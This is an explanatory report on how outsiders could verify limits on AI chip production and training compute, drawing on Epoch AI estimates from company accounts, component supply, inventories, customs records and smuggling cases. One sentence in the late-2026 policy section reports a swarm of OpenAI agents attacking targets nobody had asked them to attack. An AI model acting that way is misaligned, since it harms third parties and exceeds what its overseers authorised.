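# Verifying limits on AI training compute from outside: chip supply indicators compared with fissile material controls

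## What would it mean to check a limit on AI computing from outside?

Developers train AI models on large numbers of specialised processors, so governments could limit AI by limiting the number of processors that factories make or companies install, or the amount of calculation the processors perform. To check such a limit from outside, an observer has to judge whether a country or company has kept to it, and has to do so without its cooperation, which rules out entering its buildings, reading its internal records or taking its word. The observer relies instead on external indicators of chip production and use, mainly published accounts, customs records, satellite images and electricity data. The nearest precedent is the monitoring of fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in nuclear weapons.

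### Why training takes so many chips

Training a large model means repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model predicts its training data well. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. "Compute" means both the amount of this calculation and the capacity to do it.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that training the most powerful models of that year took about 10^25 FLOP. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of the time, can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak and might sustain 40 per cent of that in a big training run. At that rate, one H100 would need about 800 years, while some 2,900 would need a hundred days. A run a hundred times larger would occupy 290,000 chips for the same hundred days. Developers install the chips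 in large, closely linked groups because the chips have to exchange results constantly.

Policymakers are interested in chips because they are physical objects that few firms can make, whereas anyone with a copy of an algorithm can use it. Chhabra (2025), testifying to a US Senate committee for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China could close the gap with the United States. He was arguing for export controls, but the same reasoning applies to a limit on everyone.

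### From wafer to data centre

Nvidia, an American company, designs the H100 but owns no factory that could make it. The Taiwanese firm TSMC prints the chip's logic die, the part that does the calculating, on a silicon disc 30 centimetres across called a logic wafer. About sixty of these dies fit on a wafer, and some turn out faulty. TSMC depends on toolmakers, above all ASML in the Netherlands, the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. A wafer spends about three months in the factory, so a decision to start fewer wafers takes at least that long to reduce the supply of finished chips.

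The chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory that sit beside the logic die and feed it data. Three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. TSMC then joins the die and the memory stacks in one package. This step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's version is called CoWoS. At times in recent years, packaging or memory has been scarcer than wafers, so anyone who counted only wafers would have overestimated the supply of finished chips.

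Server makers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Dell mount the chips on boards. An H100 server usually holds eight, and some newer Nvidia systems put 72 processors in one cabinet. The servers go to data centres, many of which belong to Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta or Oracle. AI developers without enough data centres of their own rent capacity there.

TSMC also makes Google's AI chips, the TPUs. China has been building a separate supply chain in which Huawei designs the Ascend chips and the foundry SMIC makes logic dies without ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines. Ascends, TPUs and H100s differ in speed, as do successive Nvidia models, so analysts often convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same capacity. Without that conversion, capacity could rise unnoticed while the number of chips fell.

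### Chips made, chips installed, computing done

A limit on the number of chips made in a year is a limit on a flow. A limit on chips installed concerns the stock, all the chips in existence, or at least the part of it that has a building and a power supply. A limit on computing done depends on utilisation as well, the share of installed capacity that is in use. For a single country the quantities fit together like this:

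- stock at year's end = stock at the start + chips made + imports − exports − chips scrapped
- computing done = installed capacity × utilisation × time

Suppose a country has 10 million H100-equivalents, all installed and 60 per cent utilised, and its factories add 5 million a year. It neither trades nor scraps chips. The government then halves production. A year later the country has 12.5 million, a quarter more than before, and if owners have meanwhile raised utilisation to 70 per cent, it is doing 46 per cent more computing than when the cut began. An observer could measure the factory cut perfectly and still be wrong about whether computing rose or fell. Similarly, if owners switched off a third of their chips, factory output would not change until they also stopped ordering new ones. Over several years production tracks computing more closely, because ageing chips have to be replaced,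 but that is too slow for checking a limit meant to slow AI within a year or two.

Even a complete count of the chips inside China would miss the computing power that Chinese firms use abroad. Some firms rent it from data centres equipped with Nvidia chips, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, and in November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where such firms had found capacity for training.

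The purpose of the computing also matters, because the same chips that train a model can answer users' questions once training ends. A company could halve its training and use the freed time to serve customers without changing its chip utilisation.

### Confirming a cut and ruling out hidden excess

An observer may want to confirm a reduction, meaning that known factories made fewer chips or known data centres did less work. Or the observer may want to rule out chips or computing above the limit at undeclared sites. Confirming a reduction is usually easier, because the observer knows where to look and has earlier readings to compare. Ruling out hidden excess means making a claim about every other location. A thermal image of a cold data centre is decent evidence that it is idle, but doesn't show whether a hidden one is operating elsewhere.

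Motives differ too. A government that has made a cut and wants credit for it will leave the evidence in plain view, while one that is cheating will put resources into concealment and might even make a real cut at its best-known sites as cover. Wasil and colleagues focus on cheating. They define verification as detecting non-compliance and assume that the non-compliant party is actively trying to hide it.

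An unannounced reduction is hard to confirm because there is no stated figure to check. The observer has to estimate what the factories would otherwise have made and then explain the shortfall, which might come from a policy, a lost customer or a shortage of memory.

Under an agreed limit, a false alarm occurs when the observer concludes that a party has broken the limit although it has kept it. A missed violation occurs when the party has broken the limit and the observer concludes that all is well. (For an unannounced reduction, where there is no limit to break, the matching mistakes are taking an ordinary slump for a deliberate cut and overlooking a cut that somebody did make.)

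The observer can reduce false alarms by accepting more missed violations, or the reverse, but reducing both takes better data. Suppose estimates of a country's yearly chip output have normally distributed errors, with a standard error equal to 10 per cent of the limit, and the observer raises the alarm whenever the estimate is more than 16 per cent above the limit. A country producing exactly at the limit will then set off a false alarm about one year in twenty. A country 16 per cent over will escape detection half the time, and the excess has to reach about 33 per cent before the observer catches it in nineteen years out of twenty. Delay also matters. Wasil and colleagues want warnings that are "early and reliable", meaning that the alarm should come before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage.

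### Five methods that need no permission

In arms control, national technical means are a state's own ways of monitoring others from outside, such as satellites and other intelligence. Wasil and colleagues borrowed the term for an early list of ten ways to check AI agreements. Five of the ten are national technical means, and they list ways to evade each. The other five need inspectors on site or special rules about hardware.

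| Method | What observers would look for | How a violator might evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing | Cooling equipment, movements of hardware, and heat from data centres or chip factories | Build underground; pump the heat into a large body of water |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from employees, contractors or local residents | Impose secrecy; involve fewer people |
| Energy monitoring | Power use that suggests a large cluster of chips | Mask the load; put the data centre inside a power plant |
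| Customs data analysis | Imports of chips or parts beyond what declared sites need | Make chips at home; use older ones |
| Financial intelligence | Large or unusual payments for AI hardware | Buy through shell companies |

The case for these methods rests on precedents from other fields, some stronger than others. Economists have checked China's reported growth from outside by comparing it with the country's energy consumption, and suspected exaggeration. The customs example is weaker: Blue Lantern, a US programme, checks the buyers and uses of exported military goods before and after shipment. Such checks rely on licence conditions and usually on some help from the buyer, so they are closer to inspection than to analysing trade statistics from afar.

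None of the five methods comes with an error rate. Wasil and colleagues concede that coarse energy measurements may detect only large violations. They propose combining several methods so that one catches what another misses. That works as long as the methods don't miss the same violations, but an underground data centre with its own power plant would evade both satellite images and grid data.

The list is also mostly about finding things, mainly unauthorised data centres and training runs. Remote sensing might locate a chip factory, but the paper leaves it to inspectors to determine how many chips the factory makes. The five do not include published company accounts, an obvious place to look for that number.

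### Why the question is live in late 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called on the AI industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction but said the details needed work. The US government disagreed. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reported that President Trump called the fears a hoax and said "Whoever wins AI, wins", while his former AI adviser David Sacks suspected an attempt to get rules that would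 hold back newer rivals. The last step in Amodei's plan is coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments, and he lists the difficulty of verifying compliance among its problems.

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, have talked about AI twice. At their Washington summit in late September, they agreed to set up a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump had written before the meeting that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, as Khaleej Times reported in *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026)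 notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this.

Neither set of talks, as reported, produced a limit on chips or compute. In early December 2026 no cap on total chip production or training compute appears to be in force anywhere, and there is no public sign that governments are negotiating one. Several existing measures resemble such a cap but do not set one. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP but does not limit how large their models can be. The White House has a voluntary accord with six companies, and the milestones that CNA reported on 3 December concern external auditors, internal controls and board reviews. US export rules restrict who may buy chips and chipmaking tools, but not how many chips the world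 makes. Congress is close to tightening those rules through three bills attached to the annual defence package, as Eastland describes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

Proposals for a slowdown do not necessarily involve a compute limit. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" but asks for speed limits on AI's improvement of itself. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) proposes that companies move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI, but only after AI research has passed a set threshold of automation. It also calls on governments to speed up the development of verification technology, so that countries that distrust each other could make agreements. The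 proposed shift of resources could leave every chip installed and every data centre at full load, in which case factory output and power use would look the same as before.

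## What do company accounts reveal about AI chip production?

Few designers of AI chips publish how many they sell, but those listed on a stock exchange publish their revenue every quarter. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates the number of chips sold from this revenue. It splits the revenue between chip models and divides each part by an estimated price. When a company doesn't report its AI chip revenue separately, Epoch AI uses other evidence. Its database covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and two Chinese designers, Huawei and Cambricon. Epoch AI last updated its *AI chips* page on 24 November 2026.

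### The size of the world stock

Epoch AI estimates that these companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly half of them in that year. The number of physical chips was also about 20 million, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, because many weaker chips offset newer ones that each match two or more H100s. Nvidia accounted for about half of the chips and over 66 per cent of the computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave an earlier count of just over 15 million H100-equivalents, which corresponded to more than 10 gigawatts of power for the chips alone.

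According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of this capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that pace held throughout 2026, sales for the year would total about 25 million H100-equivalents, and the stock would reach about 45 million by the end of the year. These figures count delivered chips, including some not yet installed, and Epoch AI does not subtract scrapped chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that a chip goes into use between half a quarter and two quarters after Nvidia records the sale.

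### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia splits its reported Data Center revenue into Compute and Networking. Compute brought in $102.3 billion in the financial year to January 2025 and $111.0 billion in the following nine months. Epoch AI attributes 95 to 99 per cent of this Compute revenue to hardware and the rest to software and cloud services. It relies mainly on what Nvidia's executives say when they present the results to divide the revenue between chip models. It bases its prices on press reports, analysts' estimates and calculations of what the chips cost to make.

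In the quarter that ended in January 2025, Nvidia earned $11 billion from Blackwell, then its newest generation of chips. Epoch AI assumes that a Blackwell chip in its usual form brought in between $33,000 and $42,000. Dividing the revenue by those prices gives 262,000 to 333,000 chips, with a central figure of about 295,000. Each has roughly 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100, so together they were equivalent to about 740,000 H100s. Epoch AI's quarterly table from January 2026 lists only 201,198 Blackwell chips for the last three months of 2024, because Nvidia's financial quarter ran into January and Epoch AI spreads the quarter's sales evenly over time.

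The price per chip is the least certain number in this calculation. Nvidia sells most Blackwells in cabinets of 72, and estimates of the price of a cabinet ranged from $2.6 million to $3.5 million. Part of that money counts as networking revenue, and part may go to other firms that assemble the servers. Epoch AI adjusted for this and arrived at $35,000 to $40,000 per chip, then chose the broader range, a step it calls a "somewhat unprincipled widening".

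A production cut would make the price even harder to judge, because customers would be competing for fewer chips. If Nvidia sold 20 per cent fewer chips at a 25 per cent higher price, its revenue would stay the same. An analyst who still used the old price would conclude that Nvidia had sold as many chips as before.

According to Epoch AI, most of the 90 per cent ranges in the database run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. Nvidia's ranges are narrower. For July to September 2024, Epoch AI estimates 791,000 Nvidia H100s and H200s, with a range of 676,000 to 930,000, and 358,000 Google TPU v5e chips, with a range of 216,000 to 535,000. The data can be more accurate for changes between quarters than for the number of chips in either one, but only while prices and the mix of models are fairly stable. This is because a price error that stays the same from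 one quarter to the next largely cancels out when the two are compared.

### Nvidia's own count

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100 and H200) and 6 million Blackwells through October, excluding China. He counted the two dies in each Blackwell package separately, so the second figure amounts to 3 million packages.

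Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers, about 8 per cent too many, and 2.54 million Blackwells, about 15 per cent too few. These errors nearly cancel out in the total, which is 6.84 million chips instead of 7 million. In H100-equivalents, the total is about 7 per cent too low, because the model undercounts Blackwells, which are faster than Hoppers.

Epoch AI suggests several reasons for the gap. It may have attributed some Blackwell revenue to Hopper, which would explain why its Hopper count is high and its Blackwell count low, although Nvidia was fairly specific about the split. Nvidia may also have sold more of the cheaper Blackwell variants than Epoch assumed, or Epoch's price estimates may be too high. Rounding probably doesn't explain the Blackwell gap, since 2.54 million chips contain about 5 million dies and Huang said 6 million.

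Huang also said that Nvidia had earned $100 billion from the 4 million Hoppers, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI's breakdown of the accounts gives about $126 billion, which implies a price nearer $30,000. Some of the difference may be rounding, and some may be revenue from servers or from a cheaper chip that the model omits.

The close match for Hopper is weaker evidence than it appears. In January 2026 Epoch AI fixed a programming error that had set the prices too high. The corrected model gave a higher Hopper count than Nvidia had disclosed, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, which brought the total almost back to where it had been. The 15 per cent error on Blackwell is probably a better guide to the method's accuracy. Since the revenue and the chip count both come from Nvidia, comparing them would not expose a company that had falsified both.

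### Google, Amazon and AMD

Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips and places the orders with TSMC. Epoch AI therefore estimates TPU production from Broadcom's accounts. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI semiconductors in 2025, of which about 65 per cent, or $13 billion, came from custom processors. Google probably accounted for about $12 billion of that. Epoch AI estimates the price of a TPU by adding up the cost of its parts and applying an estimate of Broadcom's profit margin. For the TPU v7, which entered production in late 2025, this gives about $12,000, within a range of $9,800 to $14,700.

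Estimates of the mix of TPU models are even less certain, because they come largely from conversations with experts. When Epoch AI revised the mix and the margins in January 2026, its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by 5 per cent, but its estimate of their computing capacity rose by 36 per cent.

Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue has since reached $16.7 billion in a single quarter, according to Channel Insider's *Broadcom AI Chip Revenue Jumps 221% as Custom Silicon Challenges Nvidia* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing capacity of 2 million H100s. Shipments rose by about 65 per cent from the previous quarter, and their total capacity doubled. Google's share of the revenue is becoming harder to isolate because Broadcom has also started shipping a chip for OpenAI, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3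 Results*.

Amazon designs its Trainium chips largely in-house and rents out access to them, so there are no published chip sales. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), written for Epoch AI, instead estimates the number of chips from Amazon's data centres. Satellite images and company statements pointed to about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips at two large sites. The researchers judged this to be about half of the total and estimated 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million.

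In February 2026 Amazon announced that it had just over 1.4 million Trainium2 chips. The earlier estimate was 1.8 times too high, and its range did not include the true figure. Morgan Stanley had come much closer a year before the announcement by looking at how much of TSMC's packaging capacity was going to Amazon. It forecast that 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2s would be produced in 2025, and Epoch AI now estimates that about 1.1 million were delivered that year. You et al. had cited the forecast but thought it looked too low.

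AMD reports a single revenue figure for its Instinct AI chips and its ordinary server processors. It disclosed that Instinct earned more than $5 billion in 2024. For April to June 2025, Epoch AI could only estimate that Instinct made up between 25 and 40 per cent of the combined revenue of $3.24 billion, or $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion. Uncertainty about prices makes the number of chips sold harder still to estimate.

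Cambricon's annual report is unusual in giving the number of chips the company made (127,673) and sold (117,436) in 2025. For Huawei, the much larger of the two Chinese designers, Epoch AI has to combine other analysts' estimates. A Chinese observer can therefore learn much more about American chip sales from company accounts than an American observer can learn about Huawei's.

### Working from the components

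The accounts of the companies that make chip parts also contain evidence of chip production. A second Epoch AI dataset estimates the world's quarterly supply of advanced logic wafers, packaging capacity and HBM in 2024 and 2025, and how much of each went into chips for Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD.

For logic wafers it starts from TSMC, which reports its wafer revenue separately for each process node, meaning each generation of manufacturing technology. The leading AI chips use the nodes called 3 nm and 5 nm. Epoch AI divides the 3 nm revenue by an assumed $20,000 per wafer. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, has published estimates of its own for 2025:

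| Quarter of 2025 | TSMC's 3 nm revenue | Wafers, Epoch AI | Wafers, SemiAnalysis | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $4.87 billion | 244,000 | 215,000 | 13% |
| April–June | $6.03 billion | 302,000 | 285,000 | 6% |
| July–September | $6.64 billion | 332,000 | 300,000 | 11% |
| October–December | $8.01 billion | 400,000 | 385,000 | 4% |

Over the whole year, Epoch AI's and SemiAnalysis's estimates differ by about 8 per cent. Epoch AI thinks this may be because it assumes a fixed price, while TSMC charges customers different amounts and its average price changes from quarter to quarter. Since SemiAnalysis's figures are also estimates, the true error could be larger or smaller than 8 per cent.

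Even an exact wafer count would be of limited use, because the four designers took only about 10 per cent of TSMC's advanced logic wafers in 2025. Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers than all four together. If the four had halved their orders, TSMC's advanced output would have dropped by about 5 per cent, or less if phone makers had taken up some of the freed capacity.

Packaging and memory depend much more on AI chips. The same four companies used about 87 per cent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2025 and 90 per cent of the world's HBM by value, so a fall in AI chip production would reduce those totals far more.

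TSMC doesn't publish its packaging output. Analysts estimate that its capacity was 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later, and Epoch AI assumes steady growth between the two. This method would miss a mid-year dip, and it estimates how much TSMC could package rather than how much it did. Estimates of how much each company used agree fairly well. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 packaging wafers in 2024, while JP Morgan estimates 192,000. For Google in 2025, Epoch AI estimates 81,000 and JP Morgan 96,000, although JP Morgan's figure may include Broadcom's other customers.

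The HBM estimates draw more directly on sales. Micron put the world HBM market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates the quarterly market by dividing one supplier's HBM revenue by its estimated market share. Its estimates rise from $6.5 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to $11.2 billion in the fourth.

HBM sales also give a rough upper limit on chip production. Nvidia's B300, the Blackwell version that dominated its sales by late 2025, carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, worth about $4,300 at $15 a gigabyte. The last quarter's entire HBM supply would have been enough for about 2.6 million B300s, not counting any memory that chip companies had stored earlier.

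Memory sales may already have revealed stockpiling that the buyers did not announce. In the last quarter of 2024, more than a third of the HBM supply, worth about $2.65 billion, was not explained by the estimated needs of the four American designers. This is consistent with reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling HBM before US export restrictions took effect at the end of December. The unexplained share fell to 15 per cent in the next quarter.

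The component route is only partly independent of the chip sales estimates. Its supply figures come from TSMC, the memory makers and industry analysts, but Epoch AI calculates the four designers' component use by multiplying its own chip sales estimates by the parts in each chip. If the sales estimates were somewhat too high, estimated component use would be too high as well, and the error would be obvious only if that estimate exceeded world supply. The published component data also stop at the end of 2025.

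### Delays and stockpiles

Chip sales lag behind production. A logic wafer spends three months in the factory. Epoch AI allows another ten weeks (range 8 to 14) between the finished wafer and the sale of the chip, though its FAQ gives 12. Packaging starts about eight weeks before the sale.

If Nvidia halved its wafer orders on 1 January, TSMC would finish fewer wafers from about April, and Nvidia would have fewer new chips to sell from mid-June. Nvidia's financial quarter ends in late July, so that quarter's results would include only about six weeks of lower supply. The first full quarter of lower supply would end in late October, and Nvidia would publish the results about a month later, almost eleven months after it cut its orders. TSMC's accounts for April to June would be out in the summer, but AI chips make up little of its wafer revenue.

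Product launches can also make company accounts harder to interpret. By October 2026 Nvidia had begun shipping Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, but its latest accounts ended in July and included no Rubin sales, as Epoch AI noted. An analyst could have mistaken the lull between two generations for a slowdown in production.

Inventories, the goods a company has made or bought but not yet sold, separate sales from production even more. The relation is:

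- chips made = chips sold + increase in the stock of finished chips + chips written off

Nvidia's inventories stood at $21.4 billion in January 2026, including $8.8 billion of finished goods. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably intended for Chinese customers once the US government allowed the exports. Companies value inventories at production cost, about $3,480 per H200, so those chips accounted for only $2.4 billion. Yet 700,000 is slightly more than the number of H100s and H200s Nvidia sold in the last quarter of 2024. The remaining $6.4 billion of finished goods could include up to a million Blackwells, at around $6,400 each.

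A stockpile of that size could hide a cut in production. A company that makes and sells a million chips a quarter, and has another million in stock, could halve its production and keep its sales steady for six months.

The opposite happened in 2025, when sales figures left out chips that had already been made. In April the US government restricted exports of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China, and Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory. Epoch AI calculates that this inventory amounted to 600,000 to 700,000 chips. Most of them were made in the first four months of the year, so an estimate of production based on sales would have been too low.

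Analysts can roughly correct for some of this, because companies publish their inventories along with their revenue. Nvidia reports its inventory as a dollar figure for the whole company, including its gaming business, so Epoch AI has to estimate which chips the figure covers. Suppliers hold the unsold chips made for Google and Amazon, so these don't appear in the two companies' accounts.

The problem is smaller when chips are scarce, because customers take every chip they can get and sales follow production fairly closely. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips*, a May 2026 report from the Washington think tank CNAS, found that chip production had become a binding constraint on AI computing. The H200s and H20s piled up because export rules kept them from their buyers.

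Epoch AI advises readers to trust the annual total when a single quarter looks surprising, since errors in timing matter less over a whole year. This is sensible for studying trends, but an observer who relied on annual totals to check a limit might learn of a cut or a violation more than a year after it began.

### If companies stopped reporting or misled observers

If Nvidia stopped publishing its compute revenue, outsiders would lose the basis for estimating two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Even a smaller omission would make estimates less reliable. In the worked example above, if Nvidia had reported the $11 billion without naming the chip, outsiders could not have told whether the money came from 295,000 Blackwells or from more than 900,000 H20s at $12,000 each. The Blackwells would have had over five times the total computing capacity of the H20s.

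Chip sales are harder to estimate when a company stops publishing the relevant figures. Intel, for example, aimed to sell 200,000 to 250,000 of its Gaudi 3 AI chips in 2025, then apparently stopped reporting Gaudi revenue separately. Epoch AI could conclude only that Intel probably missed the target, because it had written off $361 million of related inventory.

Voluntary statements matter as much as the formal accounts. Amazon corrected the estimate of 2.5 million Trainium2 chips by announcing the number, not through any revenue figure. TSMC's revenue breakdown by node and the memory makers' remarks about HBM are similarly useful. Without them, estimates of chip production based on components would depend almost entirely on analysts' guesses.

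A company would find it harder to publish false figures than to withhold true ones, because every sale is also another company's purchase. If Nvidia understated its chip revenue, the figure might not match TSMC's packaging volumes, the memory makers' sales or the big cloud companies' equipment spending. Payments between companies occasionally become public by accident. Meta's payment of about $987 million to Broadcom in 2024 was disclosed because Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board. Epoch AI used the figure to estimate how much of Broadcom's revenue came from Google.

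These comparisons are loose, however. Analysts already accept a 15 per cent miss on Blackwell and a 13 per cent disagreement about wafers as ordinary error, so a false figure would have to be off by more than that to arouse much suspicion. A company under government orders could also keep its audited revenue accurate but mislead analysts about its prices or its mix of models, neither of which Nvidia fully reports. If Washington, Taipei and Seoul all told their companies to stop publishing, everyone would notice, but outsiders could not tell from the silence whether production was being secretly expanded or cut.

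## What do trade records reveal, and how good are estimates of China's chip output?

If chip companies stopped publishing accounts, customs offices would still record part of their trade, such as high-bandwidth memory shipped from South Korea to Taiwan for packaging and servers shipped from Taiwan to data centres elsewhere. Two countries record each shipment, so neither government can erase the evidence alone. But customs offices only record declared goods that cross a border. They have no record of a chip that Huawei designs, SMIC makes and a Chinese data centre installs, so estimates of China's own output must rely on weaker evidence.

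### What customs offices record

Traders declare each shipment's value, weight, product code and partner country, and statistical offices publish monthly totals. The first six digits of the product code follow an international system, and countries can add more. Servers fall under 8471, computer parts under 847330, memory chips under 854232 and chipmaking machines under 8486. AI chips have no six-digit code of their own. According to *GPU Market December 2024* (2024), a market report, most graphics processors belong under the ten-digit code 8473.30.1180. Not every country reports ten-digit codes, so international comparisons have to use all of 847330, which includes ordinary computer parts.

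An analyst can learn a little more by combining value and weight, since AI servers cost far more per kilogram than ordinary ones. Suppose an AI server costs $250,000 and weighs 125 kilograms, while an ordinary server costs $10,000 and weighs 25 kilograms. If a country exports $1 billion of servers weighing 1,000 tonnes in a month, the only mix that fits both totals is 3,000 AI servers and 25,000 ordinary ones. If the AI servers cost $300,000 each, the same totals would mean 2,400 of them. This estimate depends on the assumed price as much as estimates from company revenue do, and if the exports included a third type of server, more than one mix could fit the totals.

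Taiwan's server exports are probably the closest thing in trade statistics to a measure of new AI computing capacity, because Taiwanese firms assemble so many of the machines. But export records don't always show where the machines will be used. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia* described a jump in Taiwan's shipments of computers and computer parts to Malaysia that followed tighter enforcement against smuggling to China. The goods might have been for Malaysian data centres or on their way to China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) offers both explanations for why Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rank high among importers of advanced American AI chips. Taiwan's server exports could also fall with no change in the number of chips. If Foxconn moved final assembly to Texas, for example, Taiwan would export fewer servers and more boards.

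South Korea publishes its monthly export totals on the first day of the following month, months before a cut in production would show up in Nvidia's accounts. Its memory exports to China in late 2024 would have been worth watching, because the US government announced controls on advanced HBM on 2 December and required full compliance by the 31st. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues estimate in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (SemiAnalysis, 2025) that Samsung sent China 7 million HBM stacks between those dates. Epoch AI, in a 2026 study of Huawei, assumes 16 gigabytes per stack and uses a price of $15 a gigabyte for smuggled HBM. On those figures, the 7 million stacks would have been worth about $1.7 billion, though older memory may have cost less. A rise of that size in one month should be visible, but the six-digit trade code combines HBM with ordinary memory, whose price can move a lot, so an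 analyst would still have to guess how many stacks were sent.

China's imports of chipmaking equipment help to predict its future capacity but are weak evidence of its current output. Patel and colleagues describe Chinese firms ordering years' worth of machines in the months between an American control and the matching Japanese or Dutch one. They put Huawei's spending on wafer-making equipment at $7.3 billion in 2024, up 27 per cent on the year before, and think some of the more than $30 billion of equipment imported may have been diverted to Huawei's factories. A fall in imports after such a rush might only mean that firms had stockpiled enough machines. The product code also doesn't separate machines for AI chips from those for phone chips, and a factory that cut its output would keep the machines it had.

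### Comparing both sides of a trade

The exporting and importing countries both record a shipment, so an analyst can compare their figures. Economists call the partner country's record a mirror statistic. Suppose South Korea records $1 billion of memory exports to China in a month and China records $1.3 billion of memory imports from South Korea. The $300 million gap could come from false declarations, but it could also have ordinary causes. Importing countries usually include freight and insurance in the value, and a shipment that leaves in December may arrive in January. South Korea may also count goods sold through a Hong Kong dealer as exports to Hong Kong, while China counts them as imports from South Korea. An analyst therefore learns more from a gap that suddenly widens than from one that has always been there.

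Comparing trading partners' records can expose a country that declares less than its partner does. It is much less useful for catching smugglers who import servers openly into a third country and then move them into China undeclared or under a false description. If the servers went from Taiwan to China through Malaysia, Taiwan's and Malaysia's records of the first shipment would match, and the second shipment might leave no record of AI chips in Malaysia or China.

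Smugglers can also hide one product inside another. Patel and colleagues allege that companies including CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, which both dealt in Samsung's memory, supplied China with HBM attached to chips that did not work. A customs office that checked only memory declarations would have missed the HBM. Both companies publish their revenue monthly, and Epoch AI uses revenue above their normal level to estimate how much memory they smuggled, though it calls the result highly speculative.

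### Megaspeed and the estimates of smuggling

Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves about 50,000 (37 per cent) unaccounted for. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which draws on that reporting, converts these into about 111,000 H100-equivalents.

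The import figure alone would not have aroused much suspicion, because a growing cloud company needs processors. Somebody found the discrepancy by counting the machines inside the data centres, which an outside observer cannot do. The discrepancy does not prove that the missing processors reached China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, reported that by November 2026 Megaspeed had bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips and the US Commerce and Justice departments had confirmed a criminal investigation.

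Epoch AI's list of known chip diversion cases adds up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About half come from one indictment, in which US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations.

To estimate the total, Epoch AI assumes that about 25 per cent of the smuggling has been noticed, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The estimate depends heavily on this assumption. If every chip in the known cases had reached China, a detection rate of 80 per cent would imply a total of 375,000, and 10 per cent would imply 3 million.

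Epoch AI estimates 530,000 H100-equivalents from the cases, after discounting the allegations. Its second method multiplies the number of illicit sellers in China by the number of chips each handles, then adds an allowance for buyers who don't use a seller, which gives 700,000. Combining the two methods gives 660,000, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's total computing capacity, and the top of the range would be more than half.

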